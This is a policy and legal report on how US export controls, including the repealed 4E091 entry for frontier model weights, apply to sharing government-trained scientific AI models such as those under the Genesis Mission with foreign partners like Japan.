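# Export controls on model weights and the sharing of government-trained scientific models

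## What export controls are, and why government science models raise the question

Export controls are laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Governments use them to keep weapons, and civilian items that could help build them, away from rivals and hostile groups. In the United States, the State Department controls arms exports, the Energy Department controls assistance to foreign nuclear programmes, and the Commerce Department controls most of the rest, including civilian items that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the department's rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

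Officials wrote most of these rules with physical goods, blueprints and know-how in mind. Since late 2025, the US government has been funding AI models for scientific work on a large scale, in fields that include biology and nuclear energy. It has also begun to bring in foreign research partners. A national laboratory may therefore hold a model that a colleague in Japan would like to use, and someone at the laboratory has to work out whether the law allows the laboratory to share it.

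### One scientist and one file

The AI models scientists now use are long chains of arithmetic. A protein model turns a sequence of amino acids into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and outputs a prediction, such as the protein's shape. The numbers it multiplies by are called the model weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them slightly after each batch of examples to improve the predictions, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned.

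The weights are stored as an ordinary file. The program that does the model's arithmetic is usually short and often public, while the weights take supercomputer time to produce. Anyone with a copy of both can run the model unobserved on their own machine and train it further on their own data. If the developer built in safeguards, the new holder can often remove them through further training. The developer cannot take the file back. With hosted access, the owner keeps the weights and lets others use the model over a network, so the owner can log requests, refuse some of them or close the account.

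If a biologist at a US national laboratory emails such a file to a colleague in Osaka, that is an export. She also exports the file if she flies to Osaka with it on her laptop and hands over a copy. Both are exports even if she charges nothing or is writing a paper with the colleague.

A few months later, the colleague in Osaka forwards the file to a laboratory in Singapore. This is a reexport, the movement of an item from one foreign country to another. No American takes part, but the EAR can still apply because an item that began in the United States generally stays subject to the regulations wherever it goes. If the transfer needs permission, the colleague has to get it from the U.S. government.

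In the remaining case, nothing crosses a border. The biologist stays in her office and shows controlled technology to a visiting researcher from Brazil, which the EAR treat as a deemed export to Brazil. The rule covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Letting the visitor read a document or explaining it aloud can count as a release. BIS uses the visitor's most recent citizenship or permanent residence to decide which country the export counts as going to. US green card holders and people to whom the United States has granted asylum or refugee status do not count as foreign nationals under the rule. Laboratories employ many foreign scientists, so this rule affects daily laboratory work more often than the shipping rules do.

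It is harder than the example suggests to decide whether a file of weights is "technology" in the legal sense (roughly, information needed to develop, produce or use an item), and whether the deemed export rule applies depends on the answer.

### From a list entry to a licence

Most exports from the United States need no licence. To find out whether a particular export does, an exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of items that BIS considers sensitive. Each entry has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

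The entry 2B352, for example, covers certain equipment for handling biological materials, including larger fermenters, the tanks in which laboratories and factories grow microbes. The 2 stands for the category "materials processing", and the B for production and test equipment. The other letters cover finished systems (A), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). The 3 after the letter marks a concern about chemical and biological weapons. In 4E091, the code that BIS created in January 2025 for the weights of the largest closed AI models and removed in November 2026, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

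The entry also gives the reasons for control, which the exporter looks up in the country chart, a table with a row for every country and columns for the reasons. The exporter needs a licence if there is an X where the country's row meets the relevant column. For the fermenter, the relevant biological weapons column has an X for China and a blank for Japan. A company therefore needs a licence on that ground to ship the tank to Shanghai, but not to Osaka.

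A licence is BIS's permission to transfer a stated item to a stated recipient for a stated use, often with conditions. The EAR also contain licence exceptions, which let an exporter proceed without applying for a licence if the transfer meets the exception's conditions.

Many items fall under the EAR but match no entry on the list. BIS calls these EAR99, and they can usually be exported without a licence. However, an exporter needs a licence to send any item, listed or not, to certain embargoed countries or named organisations, or to make a transfer that the exporter knows will help a foreign weapons programme. So the biologist needs to know what her file is, where it is going, who will receive it and what that person will do with it. Identifying the item is fairly easy for a fermenter, because the list entry gives a volume in litres, but a file of learned numbers has no such simple measure.

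### The Genesis Mission

This problem will grow because national laboratories are about to train many more models. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order set up the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme meant to speed up research by training AI on the government's scientific data.

The order centres on the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, datasets, simulation tools, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The platform is also to offer "domain-specific foundation models". A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that other people adapt to narrower tasks. A domain-specific one covers a single field, such as genetics or materials. The training data are to include federal collections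 built up over decades, some open and some subject to classification or privacy rules.

The order required the Energy Secretary to draw up at least 20 research challenges across six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The Commerce Control List already has entries in most of those fields. This overlap will keep raising the question of whether a model trained in one of them is itself a controlled item, though it doesn't prove that the model is.

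The clauses on outsiders are short. Under section 5(c), the Energy Secretary must prepare standard agreements for working with external partners, including "model-sharing agreements". The Secretary must also set strict rules for non-federal collaborators who use the mission's datasets, models or computers, including measures requiring compliance with export-control law. Another clause calls for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users. In section 5(d), a single sentence on international work, Trump directs the White House science adviser to identify opportunities for scientific collaboration abroad "to the extent appropriate".

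Trump and the order's drafters evidently expected laboratories to share models and to obey export law while doing so. But the order contains no test for deciding which models may go to whom. It says laboratories must follow the existing rules, so their lawyers will have to consult those rules for an answer. The order also did not change the underlying law. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in its commentary that the order cannot itself provide new legal authority.

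The programme has grown quickly. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported more than $5 billion in federal commitments, over 15 participating agencies and 278 selected projects. The projects came from a $293 million call for proposals, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), while the $5 billion covers commitments across the whole government. By late November the department counted 297 projects at 369 institutions, and 20 participating agencies.

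Most of this work looks harmless from an export-control point of view. The Department of Energy cites a project to simulate the electric grid, and one challenge on the White House list is to mine decades of space telescope data. But the same list includes challenges on predicting the behaviour of living systems, detecting biological threats, and speeding up the design of conventional and nuclear weapon components. The largest single award announced in July, $60 million over three years, went to Prometheus, an Idaho National Laboratory project to design, license and run nuclear reactors with the help of AI (*Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, Nuclear News, 2026).

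Biology received more funding in the autumn. Two of the 12 larger awards concern biological molecules, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is now the department's name for AI). The University of California San Diego will expand the database of known RNA structures fivefold to provide training data for models, and the University of Washington will build tools to predict and design enzymes. Some of these projects may take years to produce a finished model that anyone abroad would ask for.

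It is also not always clear who will own a Genesis model. A Department of Energy fact sheet on the programme's modelling team describes plans for "frontier reasoning models" tuned for the department and for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. The team builds its AI agents on reasoning models from US companies. In July the Department of Energy (2026) listed access to AI models among the contributions from its consortium, which includes 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic bodies. If a laboratory fine-tunes a company's model on the laboratory's own data, the resulting weights contain the work of both, and the laboratory may need the company's consent to share them even if export law allows it.

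### Japan, the first foreign partner

On 4 June 2026, the US Department of Energy and two Japanese ministries signed a statement of intent that made Japan the Genesis Mission's first international partner. Each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years, if its legislature provides the money. According to the department's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), eleven joint teams will draw on twelve US national laboratories and twelve Japanese institutions and have access to computers in both countries, including Japan's Fugaku supercomputer.

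Japan's science ministry, MEXT, listed the partnership's eleven areas as they stood in May in a briefing for one of its committees, *日本のAI for Scienceの取組と米国の「ジェネシス・ミッション」との連携について* (MEXT, 2026). They include biotechnology, fusion, materials design, particle accelerators, automated laboratories and AI for mathematics. They don't include nuclear fission or any of the nuclear security and deterrence challenges in the American list that MEXT reprints. MEXT doesn't explain the choice, but it keeps the partnership away from the most tightly controlled subjects and leaves biology as the area where a sensitive model is most likely to come up.

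Neither the American announcement nor MEXT's summary of the signed statement mentions the two countries sharing models or weights. MEXT does describe a promise that, in joint research, each country's scientists may use the other's computing resources on the same terms as local scientists. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026) gives a broader version, in which visiting researchers receive the same permissions and approvals as domestic ones. The narrower reading seems safer because MEXT is one of the signatories and its wording is more specific.

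Even the broad version would not settle much about export control, because a statement of intent records what governments plan to do and doesn't amend the EAR. A Japanese scientist who gets time on an American supercomputer on equal terms is still a foreign national when a colleague shows them a file of controlled technology. In practice, Japan's status as a close ally helps a good deal, because its row in the country chart is blank in many columns. But that advantage comes from the chart, which long predates the partnership, and it doesn't protect the Japanese team if they later pass the file on to a third country.

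The officials knew that they had left this open. At the signing, Yasuyoshi Kakita, a vice-minister at MEXT, said that the two sides were still discussing how to handle and share important data, FedScoop reported. That discussion could well come to include weights, since they are produced from the data. The day after the signing, Makoto Gonokami, president of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, argued in *Message from President Gonokami regarding the new Japan-US strategic partnership* (Gonokami, 2026) that the partnership needs a mix of "open and closed management", with as much scientific openness as possible and protection for information that has to stay confidential. RIKEN already works with the Argonne, Oak Ridge and Brookhaven national laboratories on AI for science, so its researchers are among the most likely to ask for a model. Gonokami also wants Japan to keep control of its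 own scientific data and AI development, which suggests that Japan may set conditions on files it sends to the United States.

Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who leads the mission, said at the signing to expect announcements of more partners in 2026. He described the candidates as strong allies that share American commitments to scientific integrity and democracy. In July the White House again promised news on international engagement, but the department does not appear to have named a second country by early December 2026.

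### Models that already exist

Government-trained scientific models existed before the Genesis Mission. In 2022, a team led by Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois worked with Nvidia and several universities to build GenSLMs, language models that learn patterns in genetic sequences much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. The team trained them first on about 110 million gene sequences from microbes, then on genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19, aiming to spot dangerous new variants early. Anyone can download the weights.

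The nuclear example is a family of models named Fermi, which help engineers search records but don't design reactors. Atomic Canyon, a California start-up, trained them on the government's Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using public records from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses American reactors. The company put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

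Prithvi WxC is an example from weather and climate modeling, a field that should worry nobody. NASA and IBM trained the model on about forty years of NASA's atmospheric data and released it in 2024. Its weights are also on Hugging Face.

The Department of Energy (2026) plans to add to this public stock through the Genesis Open Models Initiative, launched in August 2026, which is to release open-weight models for materials science, fusion, biology and other fields. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is only partly a government model. The company Arcee AI says in *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) that it is leading the development, with scientists at the national laboratories supplying reviewed material. The department was still collecting training data when it announced the model. It puts applications to contribute through five stages of review,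 one of which covers "rights and handling" (Department of Energy, 2026). None is called an export-control review, though the "rights and handling" stage would be the natural place for one.

Three of these four models have public weights, and the fourth is supposed to. That is partly because laboratories have little reason to advertise models they keep to themselves. The famous examples are therefore the easy cases, since the EAR generally do not cover material already published without restriction. A Japanese scientist who wants GenSLMs can download it without asking permission.

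Files that a laboratory has not published, and may not want to, are the difficult ones. A laboratory might train GenSLMs further on its own unpublished measurements of how mutations change a virus. A team on the Prometheus project might train a model on a reactor company's confidential designs. Suppose the biologist's colleague in Osaka now belongs to one of the eleven joint teams and asks for a model like the virus one. The laboratory could send the weights, keep them and give the colleague an account, or invite the colleague to Illinois to work on the model there. Before doing any of these, it has to determine whether this partner is allowed to receive the file or have access to it.

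## The 2025 control on frontier model weights and its repeal

The quickest way to answer the laboratory's question would be to look up model weights on the Commerce Control List, which had an entry for them, 4E091, from January 2025 until November 2026. The entry came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which is mostly about AI chips and which lawyers call the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration put the rule into effect a week before leaving office. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, and on 19 November 2026 BIS removed the entry.

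Laboratories no longer have to check their models against 4E091, but the entry still shows how BIS decided which weights were dangerous enough to control and how exporters could identify them. BIS used the amount of computation that went into training. Scientific models have been trained with far less computation than the threshold BIS set, so the control would have covered almost none of them.

### Counting to 10^26

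The heading of 4E091 covered the parameters of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. A technical note defined parameters as any values the model learns in training, so they are the same as model weights. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. The exporter had to count the operations in the initial training and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and select the data.

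BIS showed how to count training operations with a very small model, a single layer in which every input connects to every output. A layer with 3 inputs and 2 outputs, for instance, has 6 weights, one for each connection. To run one example through the layer, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 operations per weight, or 12 in all. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the weights to reduce the error. This takes twice as many operations, 24, so training on one example takes 36 operations, or 6 per weight.

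Real models have billions of weights, but the same rule of thumb works for most of them. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token is the unit the model reads. In a chatbot's model it is a short chunk of text, and in a DNA model it is often a single letter of the genetic code.

BIS also counted some of the computation behind training data generated by another AI model. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data from one such model, the exporter had to include the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations used to train it. Without this rule, a developer could have used a large closed model to train a small one, then exported the small one freely.

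These counting rules could have mattered more than the threshold itself to a national laboratory that builds on companies' models. A scientific model was much more likely to cross the threshold by inheriting a company's operations than through anything the laboratory could do with its own computers. Suppose a company had trained a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and a laboratory fine-tuned it on a few thousand reactor documents. The fine-tuning would add a trivial number of operations, but the new weights would carry the company's total and fall under 4E091. A small model that the laboratory trained from scratch would also fall under 4E091 if a fifth of that training used unpublished text generated by the company's model.

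### Published weights and models built on them

4E091 did not apply to published weights, in keeping with the EAR's general exclusion for published material. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small research groups can use open models, for example, and outsiders can test them for dangers.

BIS also left room for people who build on published models. A derived model stayed outside the entry unless its developer had added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations of training, or more than 25 percent of a second figure, whichever was higher. The second figure was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a set of widely used benchmarks and assuming the most efficient published methods. (In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote 2 × 10^25 instead. The entry is the binding text, and 2.5 × 10^25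 is exactly a quarter of 10^26, so the introduction looks like a slip.)

The second figure also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations, even one above 10^26. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a better one. If matching the best published model took 4 × 10^26 operations, for instance, closed models below that level would have been exempt, and a developer starting from published weights could have added up to 10^26 operations. BIS also specified that the figure should not fall when training methods improved, so that exporters could rely on it. In January 2025 BIS knew of no published model above 10^26, so the exemption had not yet had any effect.

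### Who needed a licence

An exporter needed a licence to send 4E091 weights to any country, even a close ally. The one licence exception for weights, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, covered organisations headquartered in the United States or in 18 close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and much of western Europe. These organisations could receive the weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, but they had to store them in a facility that met strict security conditions.

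AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an archive copy of most of the regulation, includes those conditions in full. The storage facility had to pass a yearly outside audit against the security standards for sensitive federal computing. Its core server areas could have no windows, and it needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used. Exporters had until January 2026 to comply, but a university computing centre in Osaka would probably have struggled to meet these conditions whatever the deadline.

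A recipient that did not qualify for the exception could still get a licence. Law firms' summaries of the rule differ on when BIS would presume denial because BIS contradicted itself in the rule's introduction. In one passage, it said it would presume denial for every application involving these weights. On the next page, it limited that presumption to destinations outside the partner list and said it would presume approval for those on it.

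Under section 742.6(b)(14), BIS would presume denial if the end user, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters outside the listed countries. The presumption therefore depended on where the recipient and its parent were based, not on where the file was sent. BIS would have presumed denial for the Tokyo office of a Singaporean company, but not for the Singapore office of a Japanese one. The clause on weights contains no presumption of approval, which appears only in the neighbouring clause on chips. A Japanese university that failed the storage conditions would have had to apply with no presumption either way.

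If the biologist's file in the earlier examples had been above the threshold, her colleague in Osaka would have needed a US licence to forward it to a laboratory in Singapore, and BIS would have presumed denial. The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to permanent regular employees of organisations headquartered in the listed countries, which included the United States. A Brazilian scientist on the American laboratory's permanent staff could therefore have worked with the weights without a licence, while a Brazilian visiting for the summer would probably have needed one. BIS placed no new restriction on hosted access.

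### Weights trained abroad

BIS also claimed control over some weights that had never been in the United States. It used a foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction under the EAR to things made abroad with American technology. Foreign weights became subject to the EAR if they met the 4E091 threshold and the computer that produced them, or a major component such as its chips, was subject to the EAR and on a list of advanced computing items.

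BIS justified this by arguing that nobody could train a model at that scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. If a Japanese institute had trained such a model in Japan, with Japanese staff and data but on American-designed chips, it would have had to follow US law before sending the weights to Singapore. Further training on other hardware would not have removed this obligation. The institute would not always have needed a licence, however, because the same exception for partner countries applied to foreign and American weights.

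### Why BIS counted computation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to control models according to what they could do, and it used training computation as a stand-in. It relied mainly on research showing that a model's performance depends in large part on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation spent on training. There was also general agreement that, for a fixed architecture (the design of the model's arithmetic), more computation goes with better performance. BIS noted that developers of advanced models set a computing budget before they start. A developer therefore knows early on whether a model will exceed the threshold. BIS conceded that better measures might become available and promised to consider them.

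BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because it thought a control on models below that level would be ineffective. Copies of those models were already on computers around the world, and foreign developers offered models of their own. Technical experts from across the government agreed that the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security.

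This reasoning is sensible for general-purpose models, but it has a weakness even for these. BIS acknowledged that private advances in training methods had let developers of closed models get more capability from the same amount of computation. A fixed number of operations therefore corresponds to a more capable model each year.

The case is much weaker for scientific models. The link between computation and performance holds for a fixed architecture, and a protein model differs from a chatbot's model in design, data and purpose, so a smaller computing budget does not show that the protein model contains less information about toxins. The point about foreign availability also does not apply to a model that a laboratory has trained on its own unpublished measurements, since nobody abroad has a copy. Yet one of the dangers BIS described at the start of the rule was that a model trained on chemical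 compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons. BIS then set a threshold far above the computation used to train the biological models whose training figures are public.

### How far below the line scientific models fell

Evo 2, a model of DNA, is one of the largest of these. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research institute in California, developed it with Nvidia and several universities and released it in February 2025. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and the developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter. The rule of thumb gives:

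6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about 1/45 of the threshold. A model trained on the same data would have needed about 1.8 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 operations.

ESM3 is a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024. The company said that training the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about 1/93 of the control's threshold. ESM3 is in one way a better test of the rule than Evo 2, whose weights would have been exempt at any size because the Arc Institute published them. EvolutionaryScale did not release the weights of its largest model when it launched ESM3, so only the threshold kept them outside 4E091.

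The models that national laboratories have built are smaller still. The Argonne-led team that built the GenSLMs genetic language models reported using about 1.6 × 10^21 operations across its training runs, or about one 60,000th of the threshold.

A public laboratory could have trained a model with 10^26 operations. Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer has reached slightly more than 10^19 operations a second on a benchmark that uses the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. At 10^19 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 116 days. In October 2025, the Energy Department announced a computer for Argonne with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, the computer would run at 10^20 operations a second and finish the same training run in about 12 days.

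These are best cases, because real training runs more slowly than a benchmark and many research teams share each of these machines. To produce a controlled model, a biology team would have had to use all of Frontier for a third of a year, whereas training a copy of Evo 2 at the same speed would take less than three days. Few scientific projects could justify the longer run, and Evo 2 suggests that they don't need it to produce a leading model.

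### The lower threshold for biology

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, from which BIS took its definition of model weights, also set a threshold of 10^26 operations for general models. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a week after 4E091 took effect.

The two thresholds had different consequences. Under the 2023 order, a company that crossed the threshold had to report to the government on its training, security and safety tests, but it did not need permission to send the model abroad. A government can reasonably set a reporting threshold low, because a harmless model caught by mistake creates some paperwork for its developer but does not block a foreign partnership. The three models fall in very different places relative to the two thresholds.

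| Model | Training operations | Against 10^26 (4E091) | Against 10^23 (2023 order, biology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10^24 | 45 times below | 22 times above |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | 93 times below | 11 times above |
| GenSLMs, all training runs | 1.6 × 10^21 | about 60,000 times below | about 60 times below |

The lower threshold would at least have drawn the government's attention to models of the size of Evo 2 and ESM3, but it too measures only size. GenSLMs learned from the genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19 and still falls well short of 10^23 operations, while a much larger model of plant genes could exceed the threshold without raising any concern. Evo 2's developers also left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution, which a count of operations does not reflect. Identifying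 the dangerous biological models would require looking at their training data and at what they can do.

### Eighteen months on the books

BIS had given exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, amid protests from industry and US allies, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes the replacement as not yet fully worked out at the time.

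The announcement did not amend the regulation, so 4E091 stayed in the EAR for another eighteen months. In early 2026 the text still contained a worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had publicly promised not to apply, although it could in principle have changed its mind. Morrison Foerster's lawyers also note that exporters could not tell whether parts of the rule that had restated older BIS guidance still held. The practical risk for scientific models was small because they were so far below the threshold. However, a laboratory's fine-tuned version of a very large closed model would have met the rule's definition.

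The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it filed on 16 November 2026 and which took effect three days later. In the same document, BIS stated that nobody had ever enforced the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the deletions include 4E091 and several of the licence exceptions.

BIS kept two pieces of the old rule, both about hardware. One is a licence exception that lets exporters send advanced chips to private companies that develop, make or store them, except in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which can make chips produced abroad with American technology subject to the EAR whatever their destination. A supercomputer in Japan may therefore still contain chips under American jurisdiction,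 but the 2025 rule on foreign-made weights no longer extends that jurisdiction to the weights it produces, because that rule covered only weights that met 4E091.

### From weights to computing power

The November rule's new controls cover access to the chips that train models. An exporter that knows a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country now needs a licence to send advanced chips there, wherever the centre is. BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American-headquartered companies are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files certain reports.

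The new rule markedly changes how BIS treats remote computing. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows this position considerably without abandoning it.

The new limit is too high to restrict the training of scientific models much. BIS set it at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. That is about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. A customer just under the limit could train a model of Evo 2's size in about three months if the training run achieved 40 percent of that speed. The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies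 to rent the computing power for a frontier model, but a biological model needs much less.

The November rule is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments and considers changes. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Someone may ask for a new control on weights, but for now the Commerce Control List has no entry specifically for weights. BIS can still order a single developer to seek a licence for a named model, as it did in a letter to Anthropic in June 2026. A scientific model may also match one of the older entries on biological or nuclear technology, none of which depends on the number of operations used to train it.

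## Which agency's rules apply, and whether weights count as technology

The older entries on the Commerce Control List matter only if the EAR apply to the model. In *Determine what is subject to the EAR*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advises confirming which agency has jurisdiction before looking up licence requirements. Other agencies control some items that BIS does not, so a laboratory that checks only the Commerce list could miss a stricter rule. If the EAR apply, the laboratory still has to decide whether weights are technology, software or neither, which BIS's definitions leave partly open.

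### The order of review

BIS does not rank the other agencies. A sensible order for checking the rules starts with those that restrict sharing most and ends with the EAR, which cover whatever remains.

Classification comes first, because a BIS licence cannot make classified information releasable. The obvious case is a model trained on classified files. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, extends a document's classification to material that restates the same information or generates it "in new form", a phrase that fits weights well. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts do not, which could matter for a model trained on a laboratory's whole archive. Nuclear weapons information is Restricted Data, which is classified by statute from the moment it exists, without an official's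 decision.

The Energy Department's rules on nuclear technology and assistance, 10 CFR Part 810, come next. They can apply to unclassified know-how about reactors, so a model trained on confidential reactor designs, like the one the Prometheus team might produce, belongs under them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of nuclear materials and equipment, which will rarely matter for model weights. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* presents Commerce, State and Treasury as the three main regulators and mentions the nuclear agencies afterwards. That order fits most laboratory work but is wrong for a nuclear model.

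The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control items on the U.S. Munitions List and related "technical data", the ITAR's counterpart to "technology" in the EAR. According to Lawfare, technical data includes any information required to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article, and the controls cover some biological agents. Nearly every transfer of technical data to a foreign person needs government approval, even if the recipient is in an allied country. A model of a pathogen modified for military purposes could therefore fall under the ITAR.

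Whatever is left comes under the EAR. The laboratory also has to check Treasury Department sanctions on certain countries and people, whichever agency controls the model.

### Where the rules overlap

*Part 734*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's chapter on the scope of the EAR, excludes from the regulations items that another agency controls "exclusively", but it warns that an exporter may sometimes have to comply with more than one agency's rules.

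Overlapping rules are harder to apply to weights than to documents. If one chapter of a report contains reactor technology, the laboratory can remove it and send the rest. It can't reliably do this with a model, because training spreads what the model learns across millions or billions of numbers. A laboratory that trains one model on both reactor designs and ordinary materials data should expect the stricter rules to govern the whole file. It could avoid the problem by training a second model without the reactor designs, but it has to plan for this before it uses the computing time.

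A laboratory that is unsure can ask BIS to classify its model, but exporters may not treat a BIS classification as a ruling that the item is subject to the EAR. If the laboratory is unsure about the arms rules, it has to ask the State Department.

The EAR can also apply to a foreign model built from American weights. Suppose the colleague in Osaka trains the American file further on Japanese data and wants to send the result to Singapore. Foreign technology that draws on controlled American technology is outside the EAR if the American part makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed countries. The colleague must file a one-time report before relying on this rule. If the American weights account for $3 million of a model worth $10 million, or 30 percent, the new model is still subject to the EAR. Pricing the American share of a set of weights reliably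 seems hard, but this matters only if the American file was controlled to begin with.

### What government origin changes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, which defines the terms used in the EAR, includes government agencies in its definitions of both "person" and "you." A federal agency that sends a file abroad is therefore an exporter, much as a company would be, and public funding does not exempt the weights from the regulations.

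Most scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories are not federal employees, because contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories. Argonne's operator, for example, is a company owned by the University of Chicago. Each contractor has its own duty to comply with export controls and can be liable if one of its scientists violates them.

These laboratories do have easier access to a licence exception called GOV, which covers certain transfers by, for or to governments. The exception's text is in *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

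One part of the exception covers exports that a federal agency makes solely for its official use, or to carry out a legally authorised US government programme with foreign governments. The partnership with Japan looks like such a programme, provided the Energy Department can cite a statute authorising it.

Contractors' scientific staff can also use this part while performing their duties, but only if they work in a government-owned or government-operated facility or under a federal employee's direct supervision. The biologist who emails the weights from her desk at the laboratory seems to qualify, but it is less clear that she still does after flying to Osaka with the file on her laptop. An agency also can't use this part merely to pass something on for a company, which could exclude a commercial model that a laboratory has barely altered.

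GOV also authorises exports made on an official written request or directive from the Energy Department or the Defense Department. This one-sentence provision has no exclusion for biological items, though the EAR's general limits on licence exceptions still apply. In principle, an Energy Department letter could therefore replace a BIS licence for a listed biological model. This gives the department that trains the models considerable power to decide which of them leave the country.

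A third route, for exporters who support a cooperative programme on an agency's behalf, is much less useful for biology because it excludes anything controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons. The exporter also needs a contract with the agency and a written authorisation naming the items and recipients.

None of this applies under the nuclear or arms rules. The ITAR have their own exemption for transfers by or for the US government, which *Export Authorizations Pertaining to the U.S. Government* identifies as section 126.4. A laboratory has to meet that exemption's conditions separately.

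### The university co-author

Papers on government-trained models often have university co-authors, as the GenSLMs paper did. If a professor sends a copy of the weights from a university server to Osaka, the professor is the exporter. GOV has no general provision for universities, and co-authoring a paper with a laboratory does not make someone part of its contractor staff.

A few narrower provisions may still help. GOV covers technology transfers that further a contract between the exporter and a federal agency, if the contract provides for that technology. But the provision mentions only contracts, and many university researchers work under grants. Another provision lets any exporter send many items to an agency of a cooperating government, such as Japan's, for official use in that country. A Japanese ministry would qualify, but a university in Osaka probably would not, and it is unclear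 whether a public research institute such as RIKEN would. This provision also excludes items controlled for nuclear nonproliferation reasons.

The simplest solution is for the laboratory to send the file itself. Alternatively, the Energy Department could name the university's transfer in its written request, since the provision does not restrict who the exporter can be. The collaborators need to settle who will send the weights before anyone shares them.

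### Technology, software or neither

Part 772 defines technology as "information necessary for" the development, production, use or maintenance of an item. It defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" in, or convertible into, a form that a computer can execute.

On a plain reading, a file of weights is not software, because it contains numbers and no instructions. The short program that does the model's arithmetic is the software. The Bureau of Industry and Security drew much the same line in the introduction to the 2025 rule, where it described AI models as software programs and weights as numerical parameters. It put 4E091 under the letter E, for technology.

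There is a good argument that BIS was right to classify weights as technology. A model's program produces nothing useful without the weights, so the weights are information necessary for operating software, and software is an item under the EAR. BIS has not explained the classification this way and has since repealed the entry, but the argument depends only on the general definition of technology, which is still in force. If the argument is correct, unpublished weights are usually technology subject to the EAR. They do not necessarily need a licence, because most AI software is not on the control list, and technology for operating unlisted software is normally EAR99.

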